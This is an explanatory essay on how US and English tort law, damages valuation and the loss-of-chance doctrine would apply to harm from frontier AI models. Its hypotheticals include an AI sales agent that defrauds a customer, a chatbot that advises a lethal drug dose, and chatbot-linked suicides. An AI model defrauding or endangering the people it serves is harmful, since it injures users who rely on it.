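# How tort and damages law values uncertain and widespread harm from advanced AI

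## What must a person prove to win damages, and why is harm from AI hard to fit?

Under tort law, a person who has been harmed can sue whoever caused the harm and collect money. It covers car crashes, medical mistakes, defective products, assault, libel and most other civil wrongs except broken contracts. In the United States it is mainly state law, and judges developed most of it case by case.

Damages are money that a court orders a defendant to pay the person they injured. Compensatory damages put the injured person where they would have been without the wrong. In an example from the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), someone who carelessly causes $3,000 of property damage pays $3,000. Damages also aim to deter harm, because the prospect of paying gives people a reason to avoid causing it. For especially bad conduct, a court can add punitive damages, which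 are meant to punish or deter.

Tort law applies to a new technology even if no legislature has passed a law about it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, can therefore already owe damages when their carelessness injures someone. Whether those damages would come close to matching the harm their models might do depends first on what a plaintiff, the person suing, has to prove.

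### The elements of a claim

Most claims against a developer would be for negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them damage. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagine researchers who ask a new model to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. Suppose the owner of one damaged machine sues.

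Duty is easy to establish for bodily injury and property damage, because everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to cause them. The duty is much narrower where the loss is only financial or emotional. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. Under existing negligence doctrine, the customer would have no claim against anyone.

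Breach means that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that sank in New York harbor in 1944 after its attendant had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break loose (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent when B is less than P × L. If closing the hole would have cost the AI company $1 million and removed a 5% chance of $100 million in damage, the company was negligent under this test, because $1 million is less than P × L, which is $5 million. Juries usually get a vaguer test. California's standard instruction tells them to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done.

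To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's wrong, which is called but-for causation. The link must also be reasonably direct, which in practice usually means that the defendant could have foreseen the injury. The breach itself must be the cause, and this matters a good deal for AI. If a developer skipped a round of safety tests and its model later gave someone dangerous advice, that person must show that the tests would have led the company to act differently, for example by holding the model back or adding a safeguard. Causation is easier for the worm's victim to prove, because closing the hole would have kept the worm in.

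Damage, finally, means an injury that the law recognizes. A ruined computer is one.

The plaintiff has to prove all this by a preponderance of the evidence, which courts commonly read as "more likely than not". The legal scholar Richard Wright contrasts this with the criminal standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and notes that Commonwealth countries call it the "balance of probability". The rule is all or nothing, so a plaintiff whose case is 51% likely to be true collects full damages, while one whose case is 49% likely to be true collects nothing.

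### When carelessness does not matter

Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful. Courts reserve this for a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, but note that courts are reluctant to lengthen the list.

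Product liability lies between negligence and strict liability. A plaintiff must show that a commercial seller sold a product, that the product was defective when sold, and that the defect caused an injury. In principle the seller's carelessness is irrelevant, although courts come close to considering it under several of their tests for a defect. Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida held that a chatbot was one, but according to Ramakrishnan no state court has clearly decided whether software in general is a product or a service. Treating models as products would still leave gaps, because a model that is stolen from a developer's servers, or that the developer uses only in-house, was never sold. Britain has a similar split between negligence and product liability. The law firm Pinsent Masons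 reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes legal statements on new technology, expects liability for AI harm to usually require negligence, with an exception for physical harm from defective products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987.

Many scholars would prefer strict liability for AI across the board. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026), which criticizes that position, attributes its appeal to the difficulty of saying in what sense a self-driving car is negligent, or of proving that a network of billions of inscrutable numbers is defective. Ramakrishnan thinks this worry is overblown. A court can examine a company's policies, its release decisions and its product's accident rate without understanding how the model works internally, just as it can find a driver careless without studying the driver's brain. That seems right about breach, but Ramakrishnan concedes that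 the worry has more force for causation. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that different kinds of AI harm call for different liability standards.

### How a bill for harm buys precaution

The case for deterrence starts from the fact that the price of an AI product reflects what the company and its customers gain and lose, but not the risk to everybody else. Economists call this an externality. In an interview with Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that making the company pay for the harm it causes leads it to take that risk into account in its decisions.

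The quantity that matters is expected harm, the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. A company facing a 10% chance of a $100,000 judgment should treat it like a certain cost of $10,000, at least if it is indifferent to risk. The following example takes its numbers, in millions of dollars, from Shavell (2002), *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, and recasts the injurer as a developer deciding how much safety testing to do before a release. An accident would cost other people $100 million.

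| Testing | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Cost of testing | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Moderate | 10% | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| High | 8% | 8 | 6 | 14 |

A developer that never has to pay for accidents will do no testing, since testing costs money and the benefit goes to others. Under strict liability, the developer bears the cost in the last column, so it chooses moderate testing. It spends $3 million to avoid $5 million of expected harm, but not another $3 million to avoid a further $2 million. Some accidents still happen, because preventing them would cost more than the harm they cause. The government doesn't need to know which tests to require, which Weil regards as the main attraction of liability while most of the expertise is inside the companies.

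Negligence can also lead to the same choice. If courts treat moderate testing as reasonable care, a developer that does it pays $3 million and owes nothing for accidents, while one that skips it faces an expected bill of $15 million. If the developer tests, victims bear the remaining $10 million of expected harm. This affects decisions that courts seldom second-guess, such as how often to do something risky or whether to do it at all. Weil argues that negligence does not cover harm from a model that fails in ways no known precaution could have prevented. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a model can itself be careless, and points to a 2014 ruling in which Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty by marketing a drug too harmful for anyone to use.

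Ramakrishnan also objects that strict liability would lead developers to hold back products worth releasing, even if damages exactly matched the harm. Developers would pay for all of the harm their products cause but collect only part of the benefit. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that one novice learns enough to break into a digital wallet. A fully general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, although most of the benefit of better programming lessons goes to people who never pay the developer for it.

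In the table, damages don't have to match the harm exactly, because the developer still picks moderate testing as long as it expects to pay between 60% and 150% of the harm. If it expects to pay only half the harm, it stops testing, because no testing would cost it $7.5 million and moderate testing $8 million. If it expects to pay double, it moves to high testing and spends an extra $3 million to prevent $2 million of harm. Other numbers would give different limits, but small errors in damages may change nothing, while large ones lead a company to take too little care or too much.

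### Where the bill and the harm come apart

The amount a developer should expect to pay depends on the chance of an accident, the chance that victims sue and win, and the amount they can collect. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, showed that liability deters less when injurers might escape suit or be unable to pay in full. With AI, the amount a developer pays can be too high or too low, for five separate reasons. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel out, because a developer that pays too much for one kind of accident and too little for another will guard against the wrong one.

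**The amount of damages is uncertain.** A chatbot recommends a lethal dose of a common drug to a retired man, and nobody disputes that its advice killed him. Lost wages are fairly easy to count, but he had none, and the rest of the harm has no market price. Weil points out that awards for a death generally leave out what the life was worth to the person who lost it, which makes them too low. Juries can also award too much, since in practice they tend to give more for pain and suffering when they think the defendant behaved worse. Purely random error matters less because a company planning ahead responds to the average award. Weil therefore accepts erratic awards, provided they are not systematically too high or too low.

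**Causation is only probable.** Suppose 100 children with existing mental illnesses die by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, and in each case there is a 40% probability that the child would have lived without it. If courts strictly require each family to prove that the chatbot more likely than not caused the death, every family loses, and the developer pays nothing for roughly 40 deaths. If the probability is 60%, every family wins, and the developer pays for 100 deaths after causing about 60. Courts are not always this strict. Some award partial damages for the loss of a chance, mostly in medical cases. Others let a jury infer causation from the negligence. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court found it enough that the negligent act had raised the chance of the kind of accident that followed.

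**The injury has not yet happened.** Thieves copy an AI model from a badly guarded server. The model could help someone design a pathogen, but so far nobody has used it. Millions of people are at slightly greater risk, but none of them has been hurt, so an ordinary negligence claim fails because there is no damage. The delay does not by itself undermine deterrence. In Shavell's example, too, the developer pays only if the accident occurs, and the threat of having to pay later makes it test. The company will pay too little if it has closed or the evidence has gone by the time people are hurt. It could pay too much if courts compensated everyone at risk today and then compensated the injured in full later.

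**The source is unknown.** Suppose a criminal uses AI-written code to shut down a hospital's network. Any of several open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines, could have produced the code, and no company has a record of it. Victims may not even suspect AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a person whose bank login is stolen with no sign that a model was involved. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, writes that legal scholars have largely avoided the question of causation because it is so hard to decide whether AI caused a given accident. If no single developer is more likely than not to be the source, none of them pays, unless a court adopts something like market-share liability and divides the damages among them. Ramakrishnan points out that open release is therefore less likely to lead to a judgment than access through a company's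 own servers, which can log what users do, even though open release carries a greater risk of misuse. When the plaintiff can name several companies that contributed to one injury, one of them may instead pay more than its share. Many states let the plaintiff collect the full damages from any one of them, so a company with money also covers the shares of those that cannot pay.

**The harm is diffuse or too large to pay.** If an AI-run scam takes $20 from each of five million people, the total loss is $100 million, as much as in the accident in the table, but hardly any of them would hire a lawyer over $20. Some diffuse harm, such as damage to an election or to the general quality of information, may not count as an injury to any particular person. Lawmakers who try to fix this with a set sum per violation can set it too high. A 2026 Florida bill proposed up to $10,000 for each violation by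 the operator of a companion chatbot, which across many users could exceed what they lost.

Victims of a catastrophe could not collect full damages for a different reason, which is that the harm would exceed the developer's assets. A developer with $5 billion in assets might run a 1% risk of causing $200 billion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the developer's expected payment is at most $50 million, or 2.5% of that. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Insurance would raise the limit somewhat. Weil told Filan that current policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, which would cover about a thousand deaths at the $10 million per life that US agencies use.

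## How do courts put a figure on a loss that is uncertain in amount?

To set compensatory damages, a court compares what happened to the plaintiff with what would have happened without the wrong. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so almost any award beyond repair bills and medical receipts rests on an estimate. American courts refuse to award "speculative" damages, but they are strict mainly about whether the plaintiff lost anything and accept a rough estimate of the amount.

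### The certainty rule

The leading case is *Story Parchment Company v. Paterson Parchment Paper Company* (1931). Three makers of parchment paper had charged uniform prices and held most of the trade. When a fourth company started up, they conspired to keep their monopoly by cutting prices, eventually below the cost of production. A jury awarded the newcomer $65,000, which the trial court tripled under antitrust law. An appeals court threw out the award because it thought that any figure for what prices would have been without the conspiracy was guesswork, and that the newcomer had so little capital that it would have failed anyway.

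The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. The newcomer had to prove that the conspiracy caused it some loss, and it had. The jury could then estimate the amount by "just and reasonable inference", even if the result was approximate. The conspirators had created the uncertainty, so they bore the risk that the estimate was wrong. A claim still fails if the loss itself is in doubt. In *Moss v. Tompkins*, a New York case about a broken contract to put on a play, the court refused damages for lost receipts because the play might have brought in no more than the plaintiff received without it.

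The Supreme Court addressed the same question in *Bigelow v. RKO Radio Pictures, Inc.* (1946). Film distributors and large cinema owners in Chicago had conspired to give their own cinemas new films first, and the independent Jackson Park Theatre got them ten weeks after the downtown run ended. Jackson Park's owners offered two estimates of their loss over five years. A rival of similar size, in a worse location but with earlier access to films, had taken in $115,982 more than they had, and their own receipts were $125,659 below their earlier level. The jury awarded $120,000, and the Court upheld the award. It reasoned that if uncertainty about the amount could defeat a claim, wrongdoers would benefit from causing so much damage that nobody could measure the loss.

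Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed in dissent that a wrongdoer bears the uncertainty about the amount of a loss, but he did not think the owners had proved any loss. Each distributor could lawfully have chosen to favor its own cinemas, so Jackson Park might have earned no more without the conspiracy. His objection has some force because courts use the same guess about how a free market would have worked to decide both whether there was a loss and how large it was. A lawyer can therefore often present the same doubt as being about either question. An English court had avoided this problem in *Chaplin v. Hicks* (1911) by valuing the lost chance itself.

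The rule therefore helps victims of AI only after they have proved that the AI harmed them. Suppose an AI system that runs a bakery's ovens starts a fire because its developer was careless, and the fire destroys the bakery's accounts. The developer can't avoid paying damages by pointing out that nobody now knows exactly what the bakery used to earn. But if nobody knows whether the AI system or an old cable started the fire, the rule doesn't help the baker.

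### Lost profits and lost earnings

The baker can use the same two comparisons as the cinema owners. If the bakery made a profit of $20,000 a month before the fire and closed for six months, the loss is $120,000. If profits at a similar bakery across town fell by 10% in those months because flour became more expensive, a better estimate is $108,000. The baker claims lost profit rather than lost sales because the bakery didn't have to buy flour while it was closed.

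A business that has never traded has no past profits to compare its loss with. Some American courts used to refuse lost profits to any new business, but most now treat newness as a weakness in the evidence. The newcomer in *Story Parchment* won because it had sold paper before the price cuts, had an efficient plant and made a better product than its rivals. A bakery that burned down a week before opening might rely on the record of its owner's other shops. A start-up with an untried product would probably recover the cost of its equipment but nothing for the profits it hoped to make, so the AI developer would have no reason to take those profits into account.

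An estimate of a person's losses may have to cover decades. Congress created the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund in 2001 for people injured in the attacks and for the families of the dead. The fund adapted the calculation that economists present in wrongful-death cases, and its *Final Report* (Feinberg, Biros et al., 2004) describes each step in unusual detail. For example, a woman killed at 40 might have earned $60,000 a year, had a husband and a child, and been expected to work for another 22 years. The tax and personal spending rates in this example are invented, but the allowance for unemployment is the fund's.

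| Step | Yearly amount left |
|---|---|
| Pay, based on her recent earnings | $60,000 |
| Subtract 20% for tax | $48,000 |
| Subtract 25% of that, which she would have spent on herself | $36,000 |
| Subtract 3% for the risk of unemployment | $34,920 |

Over 22 years this comes to about $768,000. Her pay would have grown, which raises the figure. But her family can invest money it receives now, so the fund also discounted her future earnings, reducing them to the sum that would grow to the same amount with interest. If the interest rate equals the growth rate of her pay, the two adjustments cancel out and the loss stays at $768,000. If the interest rate is two percentage points higher, the loss falls to about $617,000. The choice of rate matters more over a longer working life.

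Tables of average working lives show how long the wages would have lasted. Life expectancy is used for income that continues after retirement, such as a pension. The fund used the men's working-life table for everyone, because women's shorter average working lives would have reduced the awards to their families. For children and students, it generally assumed the average American wage, which was $32,864 in 2000. For homemakers and retired people, it counted the cost of replacing the cooking, cleaning, repairs and child care they had done.

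Courts are used to multiplying a loss by its probability, but they usually do so only after the plaintiff has proved that the defendant caused some harm. A court may award a family nothing if there is only a 40% chance that the defendant caused their loss, but once causation is proved, it can take 3% off lost wages for the chance of unemployment.

### The value of a life

When someone dies, American law generally gives the family a claim for what it lost, including financial support, household work and, in many states, the dead person's companionship. The estate can often also claim for pain the person felt before dying. For grief and pain, juries choose a sum that seems reasonable to them. Weil noted that the award usually leaves out what the life was worth to the person who lost it.

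Governments use a different figure, the value of a statistical life, to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. This is the amount people will pay for small reductions in the risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying and would each pay $142 to remove it. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. That is the current figure in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), up from $9.1 million for 2012.

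Wrongful-death awards vary a great deal with the victim's income and age, whereas agencies normally value every life the same. The Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance in 2024 that valued a child's life at twice an adult's, but according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, it returned to a single value in February 2026.

The two figures differ most for people who earn nothing. Suppose the retired man who took a lethal dose of a drug on a chatbot's advice did ten hours of housework a week, worth $20 an hour, and would have lived another ten years. Discounted at 2%, the lost housework comes to about $93,000. If a jury adds $600,000 for his suffering and his family's loss of his companionship, the award is roughly $700,000, or 5% of the value of a statistical life.

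Suppose a safeguard costing $5 million would prevent one such death. It is well worth having by the government's measure, but a developer that considers only damages would save $4.3 million by leaving it out. In the earlier testing example, a developer that expected to pay for half the harm stopped testing altogether, and here it expects to pay for a twentieth. The low damages figure could also affect whether the developer is negligent. If a court applying Hand's test measures the gravity of the injury by the likely award, leaving out the safeguard counts as reasonable.

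Awards can also be higher than the value of a statistical life. If a 35-year-old executive dies who would have provided $1 million a year to her family for 25 years, the loss is about $19.5 million, discounted at the same 2%. A developer guided by damages alone would spend almost 28 times as much to save her as to save the retired man. It would also put more effort into making a product safe if its users were investment bankers than if they were pensioners.

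Courts could close the gap by awarding the value of a statistical life in every case. The usual objection is that compensatory damages are supposed to replace what the family lost. Most of the $14.2 million is the value of the man's life to himself, so paying it to his children would leave them far richer than if he had lived. But deterrence depends on how much the developer pays, regardless of who receives the money. A single award therefore cannot both compensate the family exactly and make the developer pay for the whole loss.

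### Agreement about outrage, disagreement about dollars

Juries have no formula for the part of an award that they choose freely. In *Assessing Punitive Damages*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997) studied why such sums vary so much. They recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and gave each of them ten short cases in which an injured customer had sued a company. Participants were to assume that the customer had already won $200,000 in compensation. One group rated how outrageous the company's behavior was and another rated how severely to punish it, both on a scale from 0 to 6. A third group named a sum in punitive damages.

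The ten cases came in 28 versions, which differed in the size of the company and sometimes in the severity of the injury. For each version, a computer drew 12 answers at random and treated their median as a jury's verdict. It repeated this many times with new juries to see how closely one set of 28 verdicts matched another. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

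| What the simulated juries decided | Correlation between two sets of juries |
|---|---|
| How outrageous the behavior was | 0.87 |
| How severely to punish it | 0.89 |
| How many dollars to award | 0.42 |

Men and women, rich and poor, and black, white and Hispanic participants ranked the cases in almost the same order, but their dollar figures varied widely. In the case that participants most wanted to punish, the typical simulated jury awarded $2 million, and 95% of juries awarded between $500,000 and $15 million. Sunstein and colleagues compare the task to rating the loudness of a noise on a scale with no top and no reference point, where people who agree that a noise is very loud will still give it very different numbers.

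Real juries talk before they decide, which may raise awards rather than smooth out the differences. Sunstein (2024), in *The outrage heuristic*, describes a later experiment in which about 3,000 people met in juries of six. Discussion pushed awards up, and in 27% of cases the jury's award was at least as high as the highest sum any member had favored beforehand. One jury whose members had started between $200,000 and $10 million settled on $50 million. In other experiments, people chose the same punitive award whether the company had been likely or unlikely to get caught, although on the economic view of deterrence, a company that usually escapes should pay more when it is caught.

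Exxon, then fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, paid for the 1997 study, though the researchers state that it bears no responsibility for their conclusions. Real verdicts provide a stronger objection. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues found in 1997 that the facts of a case predict the logarithm of its punitive award rather well, and concluded that critics had exaggerated the unpredictability. Sunstein and colleagues accept the finding but reply that defendants pay in dollars. An error that looks modest on a logarithmic scale can be the difference between $1 million and $10 million. At least one real example supports them. *Punitive Damages*, a 2002 book by Sunstein, Hastie and colleagues, describes two identical suits against BMW, in the same Alabama court before the same judge, in which one jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded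 none.

These experiments tested only judgments about punishment. Sunstein and colleagues expect the same trouble with awards for pain and suffering, which seems likely, since jurors there also have to turn a feeling into dollars. Lost wages should cause less disagreement because jurors have a salary to start from.

Weil argues that companies can cope with erratic awards by planning around the average. That works for a developer that faces hundreds of similar claims, but not for one that faces a single large accident, because one jury may set the entire award. Cautious managers might then hold back a product worth releasing because they fear a rare, enormous verdict. Awards can also be biased against larger companies. In the case that participants most wanted to punish, the typical award was $900,000 against a medium-sized company and $2 million against a large one, for the same behavior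 and injury.

Sunstein and colleagues discuss one remedy, in which jurors rate the conduct and the court converts the rating into dollars by a fixed formula. In their data, juries that only rated punishment predicted the whole sample's typical dollar award better than juries that named dollar amounts (a correlation of 0.77 versus 0.69).

### Valuing thousands of deaths by formula

The September 11 fund valued losses without juries. Families who applied gave up the right to sue for damages, and 97% of the families of the dead received payment from the fund. It added a flat sum for suffering to its calculation of lost earnings, set at $250,000 for each person killed plus $100,000 for a spouse and for each dependent. The officials in charge could find no justification for deciding that one victim or family had suffered more than another.

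According to Feinberg and colleagues, the fund paid $6.0 billion for 2,880 deaths. The average award was $2.08 million and the median $1.68 million, and awards ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million. Families of victims who had earned less than $25,000 received about $1.1 million on average, while families of those who had earned $4 million or more received about $6.4 million. The standard formula ignored income above $231,000 a year, partly because forecasts of very high earnings are speculative, but families could ask for an exception. The program also paid 2,680 injured people. It finished in 33 months, and running it cost 1.2% of what it paid out.

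Kenneth Feinberg, who ran the fund, came to doubt that it should have paid different amounts for different lives. He thought equal payments might have caused less controversy, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sept. 11 Victims Fund Is Declared an Overall Success*. But the law professor Anthony Sebok argued in *The Post-September 11 Compensation of Different Victim Groups* (2004) that equal payments would probably have made the fund much less successful. Families of high earners would have had more reason to refuse the money and sue.

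The fund's valuations were close to the government's value of a statistical life at the time. The fund put the average loss from a death at $2.94 million before subtracting life insurance and similar payments. *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (Gribbin, 2008) reports that the Department of Transportation set its value at $2.5 million in 1993. Inflation alone would have raised that to about $3.1 million by 2001. The match was partly a coincidence, because more than half of the dead had worked in finance and related fields and many were well paid. The department has since raised its value much faster than prices have risen, so for most people the fund's formula would now produce a figure well below the department's.

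A similar formula could value the deaths from an AI disaster, and a developer could use it to estimate its bill in advance. But the September 11 fund gave nobody a reason to take more care, because the Treasury paid the awards, the law barred Feinberg from considering who was at fault, and Congress capped the airlines' liability in court at their insurance coverage.

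## Can someone recover for a lost chance of avoiding harm?

A plaintiff may estimate roughly how much they lost, but they must still prove that the defendant caused the loss. Some patients can never prove this, however careless their doctor was. If a cancer patient already had a 60% chance of dying when the doctor missed the diagnosis, the cancer will always be the more likely cause of death. About half of American states address this problem with the loss of chance doctrine, which lets courts award partial damages when a wrong reduced someone's chance of avoiding harm. Courts have almost entirely confined the doctrine to medicine. An AI product that adds to a risk people already face creates the same problem of proof.

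### From a beauty contest to missed diagnoses

Lawyers usually trace recovery for a lost chance to *Chaplin v. Hicks* (1911). Seymour Hicks, an actor and theater manager, ran a beauty contest and promised stage work to 12 winners, whom he would choose from 50 finalists. He told one finalist, Miss Chaplin, about the selection too late for her to attend. She couldn't show that she would have won, since her odds were about one in four. The jury still awarded her £100, and the Court of Appeal upheld the award because the chance itself had value. Her claim was stronger because she was suing for breach of contract and Hicks had promised her that chance.

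American patients seldom recovered for a lost chance before the 1970s. In a 1981 article, the law professor Joseph King made the most influential argument for letting them do so. King imagined a man who has a heart attack and would have a 40% chance of surviving with proper care. His doctor misdiagnoses him and he dies. Nobody can show that the doctor probably caused the death, but the doctor destroyed a 40% chance of living, so King proposed damages of 40% of the value of the man's life.

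Two years later, the Washington Supreme Court decided *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative of Puget Sound* (1983). A late diagnosis of lung cancer had cut a patient's chance of surviving for five years from 39% to 25%, and he died. The court allowed the claim, but its judges wrote four opinions. One, which drew on King, set damages at 14% of the full amount because the patient's chance had fallen by 14 percentage points. Many later courts adopted this approach. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a Massachusetts jury found that a doctor who missed a stomach cancer had reduced a patient's chance of survival from 37.5% to 5% or less. The jury valued the death at $875,000 and awarded 37.5% of that, or $328,125. The state's highest court upheld the award.

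English courts, by contrast, have refused to award damages for a lost chance of a cure, though they allow them for a lost chance of stage work. In *Hotson v. East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a hospital took five days to notice a boy's hip injury from a fall, and he was left with a permanent disability. The trial judge found a 75% chance that he would have been disabled even with prompt treatment, and awarded him 25% of full damages. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, overturned the award because the fall had probably made the disability unavoidable before he reached the hospital. In *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), a doctor dismissed a cancerous lump as harmless, and the delay reduced the patient's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two. In *Lost Chance of a Better Medical Outcome*, Simons (2023) suggests they did so partly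 because estimates of the patient's prospects kept changing.

A 2015 survey by Guest, Schap and Tran found that 24 US states had adopted some version of the loss-of-chance doctrine, 17 had rejected it, four had put off the decision and five had not faced it. *Probabilistic Tort Law* (Pressman 2026) still relies on that count and adds two decisions from 2020. North Carolina's supreme court left the question to the legislature, and Hawaii's decided that it didn't need the doctrine because its looser test of causation could already cover patients who had lost a chance of a better outcome. Oregon's supreme court accepted loss of chance in 2017, and Maryland's highest court refused it again in 2022. That leaves about 25 states in favor and 17 or 18 against.

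### What the patient lost

Courts that award partial damages justify them in two ways. Most now treat the lost chance itself as the injury. The family must prove that the doctor more likely than not reduced the patient's chance of survival, but not that the doctor caused the death, so the usual standard of proof still applies. The American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarize the law for judges, adopts this theory in its 2024 drafts on medical malpractice and on remedies.

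Simons calls the theory that the lost chance is itself the injury a fiction. Taken literally, it would let everyone whom a speeding driver endangered collect damages, even if the driver hit nobody. Most courts avoid this result by requiring that the patient died or suffered serious harm. But if the lost chance is the injury, a patient who survives unharmed has suffered it too. The Restatement drafts leave open whether a patient can sue before the outcome is known, which is part of a wider debate about risks that have not yet caused injury.

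The alternative is to treat the death as the injury, accept that nobody can be sure who caused it, and make the doctor pay in proportion to the probability that the doctor did. Any rule that sets damages this way is a form of proportional liability. This approach openly makes an exception to the more-likely-than-not rule, but courts have made others. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third man, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him. California's supreme court held both liable unless one could prove that he wasn't responsible. As Simons points out, the court saw no need to say that the victim had lost a chance of not being shot.

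It is hard to know where such an exception should end. Nebraska's supreme court rejected loss of chance in 2017 partly because it feared that a "mere possibility" would become enough to prove causation in other kinds of cases. Simons would allow the exception only where the same kind of negligence recurs, its victims usually can't meet the ordinary standard, and reliable statistics exist.

### Subtraction or ratio

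The award depends on whether the court treats the injury as the lost chance or the death. In *Herskovits*, the late diagnosis raised the risk of death from 61% to 75%. If the injury is the lost chance, the natural measure is the difference, 14% of full damages. Simons calls this the subtraction method, and almost every court that awards partial damages uses it. If the injury is the death, the court needs the probability that the negligence caused it, which the ratio method calculates as 14 divided by 75, or about 19%.

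Out of 100 patients like Herskovits, 75 die. The cancer would have killed 61 of them anyway, and the late diagnosis kills the other 14. If each death is worth $1 million, the negligence does $14 million of harm. The ratio method gives each of the 75 families about $187,000, which adds up to $14 million. The subtraction method gives each family $140,000, or $10.5 million in total, because it divides the $14 million among all 100 patients, including the 25 who survive and don't sue. If the survivors did sue, the total would reach $14 million, but some of it would go to people who suffered no harm instead of to the families of the dead.

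The gap between the two methods grows as the original risk gets smaller. In an example from Simons, a late diagnosis raises the risk of death from 30% to 45%. The ratio method awards a third of full damages. The subtraction method awards 15%, so under it a doctor who did $15 million of harm would pay only $6.75 million.

Simons found no case in which a court had compared the methods, and suspects that King's article is part of the reason. In King's heart attack example, the patient's chance of survival fell to zero, so both methods give 40%. Judges seem to have assumed that subtraction also works when some patients survive. The Restatement's drafters know about the objection but, according to Pressman, chose subtraction "whoever has the better of this argument", because it matches how courts have understood the injury.

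### Twenty extra deaths

When a harm is rare, the choice of method determines whether victims receive more than a trivial amount. Suppose that 30 out of 100,000 people die by suicide in a year, compared with 50 out of 100,000 otherwise similar people who use a particular chatbot. Assume that the developer's negligence caused the entire difference and that a court would value each death at $1 million. The second column shows the results if 70 users die instead of 50.

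| | Deaths rise from 30 to 50 | Deaths rise from 30 to 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm the developer caused | $20 million | $40 million |
| Damages under the more-likely-than-not rule | $0 | $70 million |
| Damages under the ratio method | $20 million | $40 million |
| Damages under the subtraction method | $10,000 | $28,000 |

When 50 users die, the probability that the chatbot caused each death is 20 out of 50, or 40%. The ratio method gives each family $400,000, for a total of $20 million, which pays for 20 deaths at $1 million each. Subtraction gives each family only 0.02% of $1 million, or $200, because each user's risk rose from 0.03% to 0.05%. Subtraction therefore underpays these families by 99.95%, compared with a quarter for the families of cancer patients in *Herskovits*.

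When 70 users die, the probability is 40 out of 70, or 57%, which is enough for full damages under the ordinary rule. In general, a plaintiff who has only group statistics wins if the defendant's conduct more than doubled the risk. In 1995, a federal appeals court hearing claims over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, noted that about one baby in 1,000 is born with a limb defect and required proof that the rate among exposed babies was more than two in 1,000. Pressman contrasts two rulings from 1986. A man whose swine flu vaccine had more than tripled his risk of a nerve disorder received full damages, while a woman whose contraceptive device had raised her risk of pelvic disease from 3% to between 3.9% and 5.7% received nothing.

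This threshold distorts a developer's incentive to take care. In the chatbot example, the threshold is 60 deaths. A developer that expects 61 deaths can save $61 million by preventing one of them. A developer that expects 59 saves nothing, even if it prevents all 29 that it would cause. Under the ratio method, preventing a death saves either developer $1 million.

Pressman accepts that the ordinary rule can deter about as well as partial damages if a defendant's overpayments and underpayments average out. That requires a defendant who can't tell in advance whether it will overpay or underpay in a given case. A hospital whose patients have widely varying odds might be in that position. A chatbot developer with millions of users could consistently overpay or consistently underpay, year after year, and might know which from its own data.

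### Partial damages for every tort

Pressman wants courts to use the ratio method throughout tort law. Outside medicine, courts would start awarding partial damages to plaintiffs who can't show that the defendant probably caused their injury. They would also stop awarding full damages to plaintiffs who can. If there is an 80% chance that the defendant caused the harm, the plaintiff would get 80% of full damages.

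The second change is much less familiar than the first. In a 1972 case that Pressman cites, a heart patient's risk of death rose from 15% to 30–35% because a hospital didn't admit him, and the court allowed full damages. The ratio method would have given his family 50–57% of that amount. Pressman found only one court that had explicitly adopted reducing damages this way, New Jersey's supreme court in 1990, and only for patients who were already ill.

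The reductions are needed to keep total damages equal to the harm caused. Suppose one developer's chatbot raises deaths from 30 to 50 and another's raises them from 30 to 70, so that together they cause 60 deaths. If courts awarded partial damages in the first case and full damages in the second, the two developers would pay for 90 deaths. Under the ordinary rule they pay for 70, which is closer to 60, but the first pays nothing and the second pays for 30 deaths it didn't cause. With both of Pressman's changes, the first pays for 20 deaths and the second for 40, which is what each caused.

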